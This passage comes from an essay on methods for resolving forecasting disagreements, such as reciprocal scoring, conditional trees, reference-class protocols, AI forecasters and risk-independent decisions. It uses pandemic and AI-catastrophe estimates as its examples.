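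If three forecasters must predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number, they could win without doing any research by all writing zero. Karger and his co-authors argue that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will research the question properly, because the best way to match that person's answer is to do the research too.

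A test of the method in June 2021 used ten questions about matters such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, with answers due at the end of the month. Some participants could win a prize for accuracy, others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and others by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used participants' full forecast distributions, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

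In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined forecast for deaths without any new policy was far too low. They predicted 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, while the CDC counted nearly 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

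Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity. A forecaster who has found an important article that the other team will probably miss scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. Large teams help with overlooked facts, but not with an argument that the other team has read and rejected. In that case, the answers would depend largely on which teams the organisers chose. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% would have to answer about 0.1% to match a team of sceptics, and a sceptic would have to answer about 20% to match a concerned team.

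Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They propose a further contest in which a team earns credit if its explanations make the other team's forecasts more accurate. If a reader's forecast moves from p to q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the credit is

(p − y)² − (q − y)²

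A forecaster whose explanation moves a forecast from 30% to 60% gains 0.33 points if the event happens and loses 0.27 if it doesn't. This gives forecasters a reason to argue for an unpopular view they think is right, but only on questions that are answered soon enough to score.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are a way to find such questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method in *Conditional Trees* on the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it a lot, usually one by 2030 and others by 2050 and 2070.

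Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules. One expert worried that AI systems might lock people out of ordinary life. That worry became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

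Eight sceptical superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, the measure also used in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffective response, had 6.3% of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction would happen, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

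Part of this advantage comes from selection. The same superforecasters had quickly rated all 75 questions beforehand, and the researchers mostly kept those that scored well with them or with colleagues standing in for the concerned experts. As a check, the researchers also kept two questions picked at random from the bottom half, which scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best popular questions. Writing many questions and discarding most of them may therefore matter as much as interviewing experts.

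The main failure is that the two sides want to know different things. The most informative question for the concerned experts was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack an AGI that reliably does what people intend. That question had 14.7% of the maximum value for them and 0.37% for the superforecasters. Forecasters also often gave inconsistent conditional forecasts at first, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted.

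Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest a score that favours questions likely to produce agreement:

evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts with and without the event / typical spread among forecasters in each case

Suppose forecasters give a catastrophe an average probability of 10% if a certain event happens and 2% if it doesn't. If individual forecasts typically differ from those averages by 4 points, the ratio of the 8-point gap between the averages to that typical difference is 2. If they differ by 16 points, the ratio is 0.5, and the forecasters will still disagree after they learn whether the event happened.

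A small pilot from August 2025 shows that a well-chosen conditional question can remove most of a disagreement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would make six years' worth of progress in some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were told to assume that AI had become better than human researchers at month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups also disagreed widely about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians for these events were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and the gap remained even when they were told to assume a tenfold acceleration in AI. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what faster AI progress would do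 to the world.

### A written protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of these methods and of the disputes over reference classes. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The two sides agree on the event and the deadline.
2. They list the candidate reference classes before looking up any base rates. Either side can add a class, and neither can remove one. Mechanism-based models can go on the list as well.
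3. For each class, they write down what counts as a case, when the record starts and what counts as a trial.
4. Each side states its weights and gives reasons for them.
5. A third person calculates the rates, using the same formula for every class.
6. Each side names observations that would change its weights, and says by how much.

Forecasters should choose reference classes and weights before they see the rates, because someone who has seen the rates can choose classes or weights that give the answer they want. Forecasters who disagree could also predict each other's weights, as in reciprocal scoring, to check that they have understood each other.

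The chance of another pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19, measured by reported deaths, is a convenient example, although the rates of such pandemics are already known. The weights below are invented.

| Class or model | Annual chance | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 1600 | 0.8% | 60% | 20% |
| Pandemics since 1900 | 2.5% | 20% | 40% |
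| Simulation of respiratory viruses | 2.5% | 20% | 40% |
| Combined estimate | | 1.5% | 2.2% |

Waiting for the next pandemic would be a slow way to settle the disagreement. A rate of 2.5% a year implies a 22% chance of a pandemic within ten years, and a rate of 0.8% implies 8%, so ten years without a pandemic would barely change the weights. Counting new epidemics would be quicker. The 0.8% figure assumes that a new epidemic starts every three years. If researchers found that one starts every year, the rate would rise to about 2.3%, and the combined estimates would be 2.4% and 2.5%. The forecasters would have to define an epidemic first, so that they do not mistake better detection for a rise in epidemics.

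The protocol would probably do less to settle disagreements about AI catastrophe. Both sides already know roughly what each class implies, so they could choose weights that keep their estimates as far apart as they are now. They would at least have a written record of which class they disagree about and what might change their minds.

### AI forecasters as adjudicators

AI forecasters might help settle disagreements between people, since the best systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects to the comparison on one leading benchmark, ForecastBench, because the superforecasters' results were two years old and came from different questions. Hatch speaks for Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The Metaculus contest of summer 2026 avoided that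 problem with the comparison, but Hatch does not regard Metaculus's professionals as equivalent to superforecasters.

Matching human forecasters on ordinary questions would not be enough for AI systems to settle these disputes, which often depend on conditional forecasts. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that the experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

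Policy questions are harder still, because they are about cause and effect. Suppose economies usually do badly after a certain party wins an election. The party may have caused the trouble, or voters may have chosen it because the economy was already weak. The institute is testing AI forecasters on such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an election.

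AI systems also tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do, so they are least reliable in the dispute where people most want a judge. A model made by an AI company is also not obviously neutral about how dangerous AI is. But AI could do much of the work these procedures require. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast one by one, but an AI system could do it easily. It could also search for past cases and apply the inclusion rules without being told which side had proposed a class. For now, these seem better uses of AI than letting it choose the weights.

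### Decisions that do not depend on the answer

Sometimes the two sides need not agree on a probability at all. A precaution is worth buying if

chance of the disaster × damage prevented if it happens > cost

Suppose a programme would prevent $1 trillion of damage in a pandemic like COVID-19. Forecasters who put the annual chance of such a pandemic at 0.8% should value the programme at up to $8 billion a year, and those who put it at 2.5% should value it at up to $25 billion. Both groups should support the programme if it costs $5 billion a year and oppose it if it costs $50 billion. They need to settle their disagreement only if the cost is between $8 billion and $25 billion.

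For AI, that middle range is much wider. The sceptics' estimate is 0.12% and the concerned group's is 20%, so a precaution worth at most $1 billion to the sceptics could be worth almost $170 billion to the concerned group. Cheap precautions can still be worth their cost to both groups, provided they agree on how much good the precautions would do.

People may also agree on which precaution is best while disagreeing about the size of the risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend ranking policies by how many percentage points they take off the risk per dollar. If one policy would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a fifth and another would cut it by a tenth for the same cost, the first is twice as good whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. There is some evidence that people with very different estimates can agree in this way. In the METR pilot, both groups changed their forecasts of extreme events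 by similar proportions when they assumed faster AI progress. But a shared ranking of AI policies does not settle how much to spend on reducing AI risk instead of the risk of pandemics or nuclear war, because that depends on the size of each risk.

Forecasters can also agree now on what to do if a particular event happens. In 1976, advisers whose odds of a swine flu pandemic ranged from 2% to 20% could all have supported stockpiling the vaccine and starting vaccinations only after a second outbreak, if they accepted the risk of starting too late. The participants in the 2023 study of AI risk could make a similar agreement, using as the trigger the METR finding that would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1%. The sceptics could agree now to any safeguard that is worthwhile at a 1% risk, provided it starts only after such a finding. The concerned group would want to start sooner, but should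 still prefer that agreement to none.
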